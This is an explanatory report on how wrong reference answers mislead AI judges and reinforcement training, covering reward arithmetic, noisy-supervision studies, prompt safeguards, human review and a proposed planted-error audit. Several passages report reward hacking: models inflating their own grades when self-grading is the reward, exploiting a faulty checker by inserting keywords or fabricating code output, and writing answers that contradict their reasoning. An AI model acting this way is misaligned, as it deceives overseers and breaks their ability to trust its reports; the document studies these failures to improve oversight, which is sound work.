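Suppose a model answers the lease question eight times. Six answers are right, and the other two charge ten months of rent, which matches the wrong reference. The six right answers get a reward of 0 and the two wrong ones get 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43.

- Each right answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.58
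- Each wrong answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.73

With the correct reference, the figures would be +0.58 and −1.73. The wrong reference exactly reverses what the model is taught, even though the model could already solve the problem three times out of four. Training also adjusts the whole text of an answer, so it reinforces the reasoning that produced the tenth month along with the final figure.

If a share q of the answers matches the reference, each matching answer has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and every other answer has −√(q/(1 − q)). With one match in eight, the matching answer gets +2.65. So if the reference is wrong, training reinforces a matching mistake more strongly each time it appears when such mistakes are rare. If no answers match, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

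Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong reference "active" if the model sometimes gives that answer and "inactive" if it never does. Training on an active reference reinforces the mistake, while training on an inactive one wastes computation. So a model that gets the lease question right in all eight attempts won't learn the mistake from the wrong reference, at least until it gives that wrong answer itself.

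The same mechanism can concentrate an answer key's errors in the questions that affect training. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, 50 have wrong references. The model solves 800 of the 950 sound questions on every attempt, so these give no training signal, and its answers vary on the other 150. Of the 50 faulty questions, 20 have active references and so also give a signal. Only 5% of the key is wrong, but 20 of the 170 questions that give a signal, or about 12%, train the model toward a mistake. The selection rule for Humanity's Last Exam concentrated errors in a similar way.

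### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Some studies have found that models learn well from very unreliable rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give a simple reason why this can happen. If an error reverses every reward in a group, it changes the sign of every advantage and nothing else. If such errors occur at random with probability p each time the question comes up, then:

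expected advantage = (1 − 2p) × correct advantage

With p at 10%, a right answer that should get +0.58 gets +0.46 on average. Over 20 passes through the data, the model sees about 18 correct lessons on that question and two reversed ones. It learns more slowly, but in the right direction. (Training algorithms usually also cap the size of each update, so the formula is only approximate.)

Suppose instead that 10% of the questions have a fixed wrong reference, and that every group has six right answers and two that match the mistake. The average over all questions is still +0.46, but 90% of the questions get the full +0.58 and the other 10% get −0.58 on all 20 passes. More training therefore helps to cancel random errors but makes fixed ones worse.

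*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the direction of learning with a single number:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If J is positive, errors mostly slow training. If J is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors reproduced this boundary at zero. In the example above, J is 0.8 over the whole set, which predicts slightly slower learning, but it is −1 on every question with a wrong reference.

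Real judges don't always follow a wrong reference, and their error rates in earlier experiments give a rough estimate of J. If a judge rejects three quarters of the right answers and all the wrong ones, as Krumdick's judges may have come close to doing, J is +0.25, so the reward is weak but still favors right answers. In the swapped-reference study, where the wrong answers all repeat the reference's mistake, GPT-4o's rates on science questions with plausible swaps give a J of −0.54, and GPT-5's give −0.96. GPT-5, the newer judge, follows references more closely, so training on its grades would reinforce the mistake more strongly.

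At GPT-4o's rates, J turns negative once about 10% of the wrong answers match the incorrect reference, assuming the judge rejects all the other wrong answers.

### Training on wrong references

In the training experiments that follow, a program usually checked the model's answers against the reference. These experiments test how wrong references affect a model in training, but not what happens when the model also uses those references to grade its own answers.

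Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 800 maths problems and replaced between 10% and 90% of the references. Inactive replacements were strings the model was unlikely to produce, and active ones were wrong answers it had just given. The table shows average scores on six sets of maths problems and three sets of questions on other subjects. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on the maths sets and 27.7 on the others.

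| Wrong references | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active mistakes in the references did more damage at every level. The model still improved when they made up 70% of its references, but at 90% it ended up worse than it started. Early in training, its accuracy rose about equally on questions with right and wrong references. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's shared parameters, since an update that improves its reasoning on a question with a right reference also helps on one with a wrong reference.

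Their analysis puts the tolerable share of wrong references at:

threshold = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

γ measures how strongly progress on a sound question carries over to a faulty one, and G_c and G_n are the average advantage sizes on sound and faulty questions. If the two sizes are equal and γ is 0.5, the threshold is one third. The result assumes the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong reference answer. That assumption fails for misconceptions the model already holds, which are also the mistakes it is most likely to share with a reference written by a similar model.

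*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaced some references with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. When up to 30% of the references were wrong, most models did about as well as with the original references. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% wrong, but Llama models got worse at 50% and above. The Llama models' reward during maths training hardly changed with the share of wrong references, so the models were apparently learning the wrong answers as easily as the right ones.

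In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the claim that training is robust to wrong references. An earlier study had used answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that were marked incorrect as its wrong references, and Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of them were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and the original checker had missed some correct answers in an unusual format. Zhu and Kang removed these and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong references. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on correct references. The average drop across the tests grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong references to 9.8 points with 100%.

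They also tested human mistakes. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a set of questions that a model must translate into database queries, and found errors in 372. Five models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. This is probably the best evidence on naturally occurring wrong references, because nobody selected the mistakes to fit a theory.

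### How robust is training, then?

Plesner and colleagues report the strongest evidence that training can tolerate grading errors. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and flipped the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the average score stayed within 1 point of the score with clean rewards, and at 30% it was within about 2 points. The margins of error allow for larger losses, up to 2.9 points at 20%. They drew new errors each time a question came up, so they didn't test a reference answer that stays wrong.

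Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of the disagreement comes from the kind of error. Random flips and a model's own mistakes can have very different effects at the same error rate, and real judges' errors seem to do more harm than random ones. In one study they cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. The tasks differ, but a judge that was wrong 19% of the time did more damage there than random flips at 20% did in Plesner's experiment.

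The choice of baseline also matters, because a model can improve a great deal over its untrained version and still do much worse than it would have with correct references. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, entirely wrong references gave about the same result as rewarding the model for putting its answer in the required box. Much of the improvement in such experiments may therefore come from learning the format, or from skills the model already had.

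Qwen's scores on MATH-500, a standard maths test, are weak evidence that faulty rewards taught it to reason, because it had probably seen many of the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. This matters because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

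### When the model's own grade is the reward

When a model's own grade is its reward, giving itself high grades is much easier than learning the task. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests this directly. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measure of success instead of doing the task. Africa and Ting argue that if an honest grade averages at most r, which is less than 1, then a model that always awards itself 1 gains at least 1 − r in every round, however bad its answers are.

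They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. In one condition the model's grade was its reward. In a second, the model graded itself in the same way, but the reward came from an outside measure. In a third, there was no self-grade. The difference between the first two isolates the effect of turning the grade into a reward:

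grade inflation = average self-grade − average measured accuracy

Inflation reached about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews when a model's own grade was its reward. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. The model that didn't grade itself had an accuracy of about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn some of the task even while it overgrades itself.

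The figure of 0.92 overstates the effect of the reward. Inflation on summaries was already about 0.55 when the grades did not affect the reward, which leaves a difference of about 0.37. Part of the 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because Africa and Ting measured accuracy with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores low. The fall in accuracy from 0.20 to 0.05 is better evidence, since both figures are on the same scale. The study covers only two small models, and neither was given a reference when it graded itself.

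An outside reference would make such inflation harder if the judge had to compare the answer with it faithfully. A reference the model writes itself gives less protection, because the model can learn to write answers and references that agree. Training on a majority vote is similar. The model answers the same question many times, its most common answer becomes the reference, and the answers that match it are rewarded.

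Rewards based on the majority answer are surprisingly accurate at first. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong majority answer can still give mostly correct rewards. For example, if ten answers are all wrong and the most common one appears twice, the other eight correctly get no reward. As training makes the model more consistent, more of its answers match the wrong majority and earn a reward. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting helped only models with extra maths training, and that rewarding a model for its own confidence eventually ruined performance in every setting they tried.

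In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues show why errors that a model can learn to trigger are so harmful. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added faults to the checker. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the model switched formats and eventually did about as well as with a sound checker. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and stopped improving too early. When the keyword was "python", the model wrote computer code that it couldn't run, made up the output, and ended up getting almost no answers right.

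A single wrong reference doesn't create a shortcut of this kind, because matching it raises the grade on only one question. But if one model wrote all the references and always charged leases for a month too many, a model in training could learn to add the extra month as a rule. The mistake would then appear in its answers to new questions, and checking them against more references from the same source wouldn't reveal it.

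### Revising on bad advice

Even without training, a grade can also do harm by prompting a model to revise a good answer. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check. They had a judge report faults in 1,080 responses, asked the model that wrote each response to revise it, and ran the program again. The other two tests used HaluEval, the question set from their reference experiment, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

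| After one revision | IFEval requirements met | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the needed information | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the needed information | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report of the checked errors | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task lowered the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it feedback raised the share to 87%. Both sets of revisions fixed about the same number of faults, 90 and 98, but the judge's feedback led the model to break 331 requirements it had met, compared with 56 without feedback. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of these as faults, and the other 146 were side effects of other edits. In a smaller test with three rounds of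 feedback, the share fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

An empty request to revise isn't always safer, and on GSM8K it was the most harmful option, breaking 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a requirement by rereading the instruction but has no new information for checking a finished calculation, so it may treat the request as evidence that its answer was wrong.

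This experiment tests missing information, not wrong references. A judge without the task makes scattered complaints, whereas a judge with a wrong reference would give the same specific correction every time. That could be worse in one respect, because once the model changes $7,875 to the reference's $8,750, the judge will accept the answer and the loop will end with an apparent success.

The closest evidence in the same paper comes from a test of how well models answer questions. Kumar and colleagues gave two models a plausible false answer presented as background knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 then answered 33% of the questions correctly, down from 45% with no background. Llama-3.1-8B went from 32% to 36%, so the false answer didn't hurt the weaker model, which had less knowledge to begin with.

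### Is checking easier than answering?

The case for self-verification rests on the idea that checking an answer takes less skill than finding it. For example, the faulty triangle reference from MT-Bench states that the points (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) lie on one line. A checker can refute this without the area formula, because the line from the first point to the second slopes down and the line from the first to the third slopes up.

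*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a model that writes mathematical proofs and checks them itself. DeepSeek trained a verifier to find faults in proofs and added "meta-verification", a check that greatly reduced the number of faults the verifier made up. It rewarded the proof writer for finding and fixing problems before submitting a proof. The laboratory also spent more computation on checking the hardest proofs and used the results to train the verifier further, without human labels. The model did very well on competition problems, which is strong evidence that self-checking can support real progress.

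This approach doesn't depend on a single answer key, but its automatic labels serve part of the same purpose. If the verifier consistently misses a certain fault, it will label proofs with that fault as sound, and the next verifier will be trained on those labels. More computation may not correct this. When Buvanesh and colleagues had models score their own solutions more often, the scores became more consistent but remained almost as biased.

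Checking also gets harder as answers improve. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that verifiers without a reference answer caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are more convincing. The verifiers also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

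Formal proof comes closest to certain checking. A program such as Lean can confirm every step of a proof, but not that the formal statement matches the original problem. If someone has translated the problem incorrectly, the formal statement acts as a wrong reference. An audit of five benchmarks for formal proofs reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

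If a judge is told in its prompt that the reference is correct and is asked only to compare the answer with it, the judge has little reason to look for faults in the reference and loses much of the advantage of checking.

### Overseers who can't check the reference

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI work that people can't fully check unaided. It most needs judges for problems where the reference answers are least certain. An overseer who can't solve a problem usually can't tell whether its reference answer is right. In the audit of Humanity's Last Exam, experts mostly couldn't decide whether the doubtful answers in physics and engineering were valid. If an overseer who can't check the reference is told that a model's answer contradicts it, they would naturally conclude that the model made a mistake.

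Average reward and average accuracy can both be misleading signs of progress. In Zhu and Kang's training runs, the model's average reward was 149% higher with wrong references than with correct ones, because the wrong references were its own earlier mistakes, which it could easily reproduce. An overseer watching only the reward would have preferred the run that produced the worse model. In one study of majority-vote training covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, average accuracy stayed level or rose even though models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it on only 0.7%.

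Wrong references also cause a larger share of rejections as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, the judge always follows the key, and the model never makes the same mistakes as the key. If the model answers 60% of questions correctly, about 7% of its rejected answers are right. That share rises to 31% when the model is 90% accurate and 71% when it is 98% accurate, so most rejections then come from errors in the key, even though the key hasn't changed.

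Training on those rejections would suppress correct answers where the model knows more than its supervisor. The eight-answer example suggests this effect is limited, because a wrong reference changes nothing if the model never gives the answer that matches it. Knowledge the model holds firmly should therefore survive better than knowledge it is still acquiring. But the model's answers probably still vary on questions where it has only recently come to know more than its supervisor.

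A model may also learn to give the wrong answer without coming to believe it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 discusses what the company calls "answer thrashing". Claudius Papirus's video *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor* describes a maths problem for which training had supplied an incorrect answer. The model repeatedly worked out the right answer, 24, and then wrote 48. This second-hand account of a single case can't show how common the behavior is, but it suggests that a wrong reference could lead a model to state an answer that contradicts its reasoning, which would make both harder for an overseer to interpret.

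Adding more model judges gives an overseer little independent evidence if the judges make the same errors. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey estimated that nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Keeping the self-grade out of the reward removed much of the inflation in Africa and Ting's experiment, but they are concerned that a more capable model that understands how people use its grades could still have a reason to inflate them, for instance to influence whether a company deploys it. They didn't observe this in the small models they tested, and their experiment wasn't designed to detect it.

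## Which safeguards reduce the damage?

Any safeguard that makes a judge rely less on references also loses some of the benefit of correct ones, and most references are correct. Changing the prompt is the easiest safeguard, but researchers ran the best-known trials of it for a different purpose.

### Changing the prompt

*Judging Against the Reference* tested four alternatives to its standard grading prompt on GPT-4o. One told the judge to base its verdict only on the reference, and another included examples of grading with swapped references. The other two asked for step-by-step reasoning, either once or several times with a majority vote. The table shows the accuracy gap between original and swapped references, in percentage points.

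| Prompt | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap | PopQA, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Firmer instruction | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Graded examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning with a vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

A small gap means the judge follows the reference, which is the wrong aim if the reference may be false. A prompt that closes the gap makes the judge reproduce the reference's errors more closely.

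Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o resist absurd reference answers but made it follow plausible wrong ones more often, and the plausible kind is what a real answer key is likely to contain. On SciQ with random swaps, accuracy under reasoning was 66.2 points lower with the swapped references than with the originals. Accuracy with the swapped references was therefore at most 33.8%, so at least 66% of the verdicts were factually right, compared with 50% under the standard prompt. GPT-4o must have accepted at least 32% of the true answers, up from 14.5%. On PopQA with plausible swaps, only 13% of the verdicts were factually right under the standard prompt. If accuracy with the original references stayed near 98%, reasoning reduced this to about 4%.

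A prompt meant to get at the truth could present the reference answer as uncertain. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested this with correct answers. Eight judges looked for faulty steps in 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The judges' balanced accuracy averaged 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 when the prompt called the answer unverified, and 0.796 when it called the answer known to be correct. Calling the answer unverified therefore lost about half the benefit of providing a correct one.

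The study didn't combine the cautious label with false answers, so it can't show how well the label protects against them. In Jeripity Venkata's question-answering experiment, a warning that the document might contain errors worked well for GPT-5.5 but poorly for DeepSeek V3. The label's protection probably varies as much between judges.

### Judging before seeing the reference

A judge can also give a verdict before it sees the reference. In another condition of the physics experiment, the researchers showed each judge its own earlier verdict and the true answer, then let it revise the verdict. The judges then identified the exact step that was wrong in 42% of faulty solutions, compared with 38% when they had the answer from the start and 26% when they never saw it.

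However, having already given a verdict did little to stop the judges from changing it. When a solution's final answer was wrong, the judges reversed 93.8% of their earlier passes after seeing the true answer. When the final answer was right but a step was faulty, they reversed only 18.0%. They were mostly responding to a mismatch between the solution's final answer and the reference, and a false reference would create the same mismatch.

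Seven of the judges also graded solutions after being given a false answer that the prompt described as known to be correct, this time without seeing an earlier verdict. On 50 sound solutions, giving judges a wrong answer from another model raised the share they marked as faulty by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new complaints, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, so the complaint would have looked like a specific finding to an overseer.

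The researchers then took 82 faulty solutions and told judges that each solution's wrong answer was correct. The share of these solutions that judges marked as faulty was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. Being a better judge didn't prevent this. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate judge without an answer, went from catching 83% of these faulty solutions to catching 19%.

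In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact faulty step without seeing a reference answer. When shown a false reference answer that matched the solution's, judges passed 98 of these solutions, compared with 2 when shown the true answer. This suggests storing the blind verdict where the judge can't overwrite it and comparing it with the later verdict. The experiment didn't test this safeguard, since it measured only what judges did when they could revise.

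Having the model also grade without the reference would add a second grading for every answer, and that blind verdict is weak on hard questions. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) describes a judge without a reference as implicitly solving the question and comparing answers. On that account, a judge that can solve 60% of questions would reject about 40% of right answers. The paper allows for exceptions where a simple check is enough, such as checking the units. It also assumes that the judge's solution is independent of the candidate answer, which is hard to believe when the judge wrote both.

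### Letting the judge report a conflict

A judge that can answer only "Correct" or "Incorrect" cannot report that the reference looks wrong. Adding a way to report this is easy, but when Shah and colleagues did so in the experiment on outdated standards, every judge except Gemini failed to report most of the conflicts.

Some grading systems already produce reports that could include doubts about the answer key. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), on marking handwritten university exams with Anthropic's coding agent, reproduces one such report. The system gave a student's drawing 0 out of 1 with medium confidence, noted that the lines were hard to make out, and recommended that the instructor look again and consider 0.5 or 1. The report covers uncertainty about the student's answer, and adding an entry for doubts about the answer key would be a small change.

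A judge can also abstain when it is unsure. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had judges grade answers without a reference. If a judge's uncertainty was below a threshold, its verdict stood. Otherwise the judge searched the web and graded again, and if its uncertainty was still above a second threshold, it gave no verdict. The researchers set both thresholds using half of the data so that the share of wrong verdicts among those given should stay below a chosen limit.

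In one of their pairings, Qwen3-8B judged its own answers. The table shows the share of answers on which it gave a verdict.

| Question set | No search, 20% error limit | With search, 20% error limit | With search, 10% error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 63% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 4% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 2% |

Observed error rates stayed within the limits in every pairing, and new searches on two of the question sets about three months later gave similar results. But on the two harder sets, staying within a 10% limit meant leaving nearly everything to human reviewers, whom the study didn't include. The limit also applies to both kinds of error combined, so most of the permitted errors could be false acceptances.

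This method still relies on references indirectly, because the researchers decided which verdicts were right by having a small model compare each answer with a reference. If those references contain errors, the limit applies to disagreement with the references, not to factual mistakes.

### More than one reference

Comparing two references for the same question can reveal errors in either one. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, exactly one will be wrong on 18% of questions and both will be wrong on 1%. Comparing them would therefore expose nearly all the errors, but it requires a second set of references and a decision on every conflict. The second set needn't be expensive, since Krumdick's judges did almost as well with model-written references that people had checked as with human-written ones.

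Independent answer keys are difficult to get. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that reasoning errors in GSM8K and faulty keys in MMLU-Pro reappeared in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants. If two keys are each wrong on 10% of the questions, and half of those errors come from a common source, both keys give the same wrong answer on 5% of the questions, and comparing them won't reveal those errors.

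Even when references come from the same source, comparing them can expose some errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* describes a tax benchmark in which one program applied a floor of zero but the program that calculated the final answers didn't. Restoring the floor changed 27 of 300 reference answers. In a bankruptcy benchmark, one reference gave $4,450 as the most property a debtor could protect from creditors, but another allocated $8,200. At least one must be wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't show which.

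In these cases, people compared references during an audit. Giving a judge several references at once is a different safeguard, and its effect on verdicts would need a separate test. Mahdavi and colleagues choose the solution most similar to the proof, which helps with alternative methods but doesn't reveal whether that solution is faulty.

### Sending disagreements to people

Checking every reference by hand takes a lot of work, so several teams have used disagreement to decide what people should check. In their physics experiment, Yeadon and colleagues ranked 1,151 answers by how much five judges disagreed when marking without a solution. The 20% of answers with the most disagreement contained 59% of the total marking error. If people marked those answers instead, the judges' average error would fall from 0.127 on all the answers to 0.065 on the rest.

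Checking the answers on which judges disagreed worked because the questions had one right answer, so any disagreement meant that at least one judge was wrong. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.85 for these questions, 0.40 for longer university exam questions and −0.28 for essays, where checking at random would have been better.

Reviewing questions that a model always fails can also reveal faulty references. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions from several benchmarks on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. In the three benchmarks built from published exercises, 148 of 152 apparent failures came from the benchmark or the grading program, and the other 4 were mistakes by the model. One grading program had marked P/(3√6) wrong because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

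GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116, and the average number of accepted answers fell from about 96 to 91. The higher score therefore comes mostly from removing questions the model had failed. The removals may well be justified, but reviewers who look only at failures can't find questions where the model's answer matches a wrong answer in the key.

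Statistical flags widen the search for flawed questions a little. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used patterns in models' scores to flag suspect questions, and in the best case 84% of the top 50 flagged questions had real flaws. *Beyond Accuracy* rechecked the answer keys for questions that nearly every model had failed. That rule misses any mistake that most models share with the key.

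In the invented example of 1,000 self-graded answers, having people review the cases where the judge's blind verdict conflicts with the reference could remove most of the errors. Suppose the judge now compares answers perfectly with the outside reference, which is wrong 10% of the time, and its blind verdict is as accurate as its earlier grading without a reference. Following the reference alone causes 81 errors, 80 of them false rejections. The blind verdict and the reference conflict on about 192 answers. If people settle all of those correctly, only about 4 errors remain.

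The result is much worse if the reference shares the model's mistakes. If it repeats 50 of the model's 200 wrong answers, and the blind verdict accepts 40% of those, 20 false acceptances never appear as conflicts. People would find them only if they also checked a random sample of the cases without conflicts.

Reviewers need categories for recording what they find. For *AutoVerifier* (2026), which improves programs that compare answers with references, the researchers sorted 80 disagreements into errors by the verifier, unclear references, questions with several valid answers, and probable faults in the label or reference. They did not see the system's reasons for its verdicts, so a persuasive explanation was less likely to sway them. A reviewer who sees the reference can still be swayed by it, so part of the sample should go to people who solve the question unaided.

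### Tools and proofs in place of a reference

If a program can calculate or check the answer, nobody has to write a reference by hand. A program produced the key for the solar-cell questions. When Han and colleagues' two small judges graded without that key, their grades implied accuracies of 48% and 62% for systems that were right 20% of the time. But the 27 faulty tax answers also came from a program. Calculating answers avoids careless slips, but an error in the program can affect every question of the same type.

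Automatic verifiers can also filter out incorrect references. *Cliff* (2026) trains models with feedback from a teacher model that looks for the first mistake in a solution. The teacher judged less accurately when it had an incorrect reference solution, so the method uses only reference solutions that a verifier has confirmed. With correct references, the teacher's accuracy was above 90%, and it placed the first mistake within about three sentences of its actual position on average. The filter discards questions without a confirmed solution, which are likely to be the hardest. It also makes mistakes when whatever the verifier checks against is wrong.

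Formal proof still depends on a correct formal statement. Checkers for ordinary written proofs don't need one, but measuring how well they work requires reference answers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests whether a verifier can locate errors that mathematicians later corrected in their own papers. GPT-5.4 mini decides whether the location the verifier gives matches the recorded one, and accepts any location inside it. If the record says only "Theorem 1", the verifier can get credit for pointing to the wrong part of that theorem, as the paper acknowledges.

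### An audit with planted errors

None of these measurements isolates the effect of a wrong outside reference on a model grading its own answers. A team that relies on self-grading can measure this effect in its own system by planting wrong references. The full design below is a proposal, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* recommends its central step, changing only the reference, as an inexpensive test.

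1. Collect questions with answers that people or a program have verified. Have the judge model and another model answer them, and label every answer as right or wrong.
2. Write a wrong reference for each question, preferably using a real mistake by a model. For some of the wrong answers, the reference should repeat the answer's own mistake.
3. Grade every answer twice in separate prompts, once with each reference, so that half of the references are wrong.
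4. Report false rejections and false acceptances separately for the judge's own answers and the other model's, and for right and wrong references.

A planted error rate of 50% is far higher than the error rate in a real answer key, but a judge that sees one answer per prompt can't detect this. If the judge grades many answers in one conversation, the planted rate should be realistic, because frequent errors could make it suspicious.

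The team can then reweight the results to match the error rate of its real answer key. Suppose the judge rejects 5% of right answers when the reference is right and 70% when the reference is wrong, and the team estimates that 8% of the references in its real key are wrong. The expected false rejection rate is 0.92 × 5% + 0.08 × 70%, or 10.2%.

The sample size depends on the margin of error. For a rate p and a margin E at 95% confidence, the number of answers needed is:

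n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

The required sample is largest when p = 0.5. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 0.9604 / 0.0025, which rounds up to 385. The audit needs 385 answers of each of three kinds from each of the two models: right answers, wrong answers that match the planted reference, and wrong answers that don't. The total is 2,310 answers and 4,620 gradings. The gradings take little effort, but verifying the labels may take more. A margin of 10 points needs only 97 answers per group, or 582 in all.

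These figures apply to each error rate separately. With 385 answers per group, the difference between the error rates for own and other answers has a margin of error of about 7 points, and reducing it to 5 would take 769 answers per group. Studies with small samples can easily miss self-preference. In the physics experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught faulty solutions from their own model families at rates 7 to 12 points higher or lower than for other solutions, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

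The formula assumes the answers in a group are independent, so each group should have only one answer per question. The two models' wrong answers should come from the same questions where possible, so that differences in difficulty don't look like self-preference. Badshah and colleagues' exact method is safer for rare errors. If a judge makes no errors on 385 answers, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.8%.

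The team can then use the same answers to test whether a safeguard is worth using. Suppose that labeling the reference unverified cuts false rejections from 70% to 40% when the reference is wrong, but raises them from 5% to 8% when it is right. The label then reduces total false rejections only if more than about 9% of the references are wrong. For the key with 8% wrong references, it would raise the rate slightly, from 10.2% to 10.6%. The team would also have to check how the label affects false acceptances.

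An audit goes out of date when the judge changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts the study examined, so rerunning a small part of the audit could serve as a regular check.
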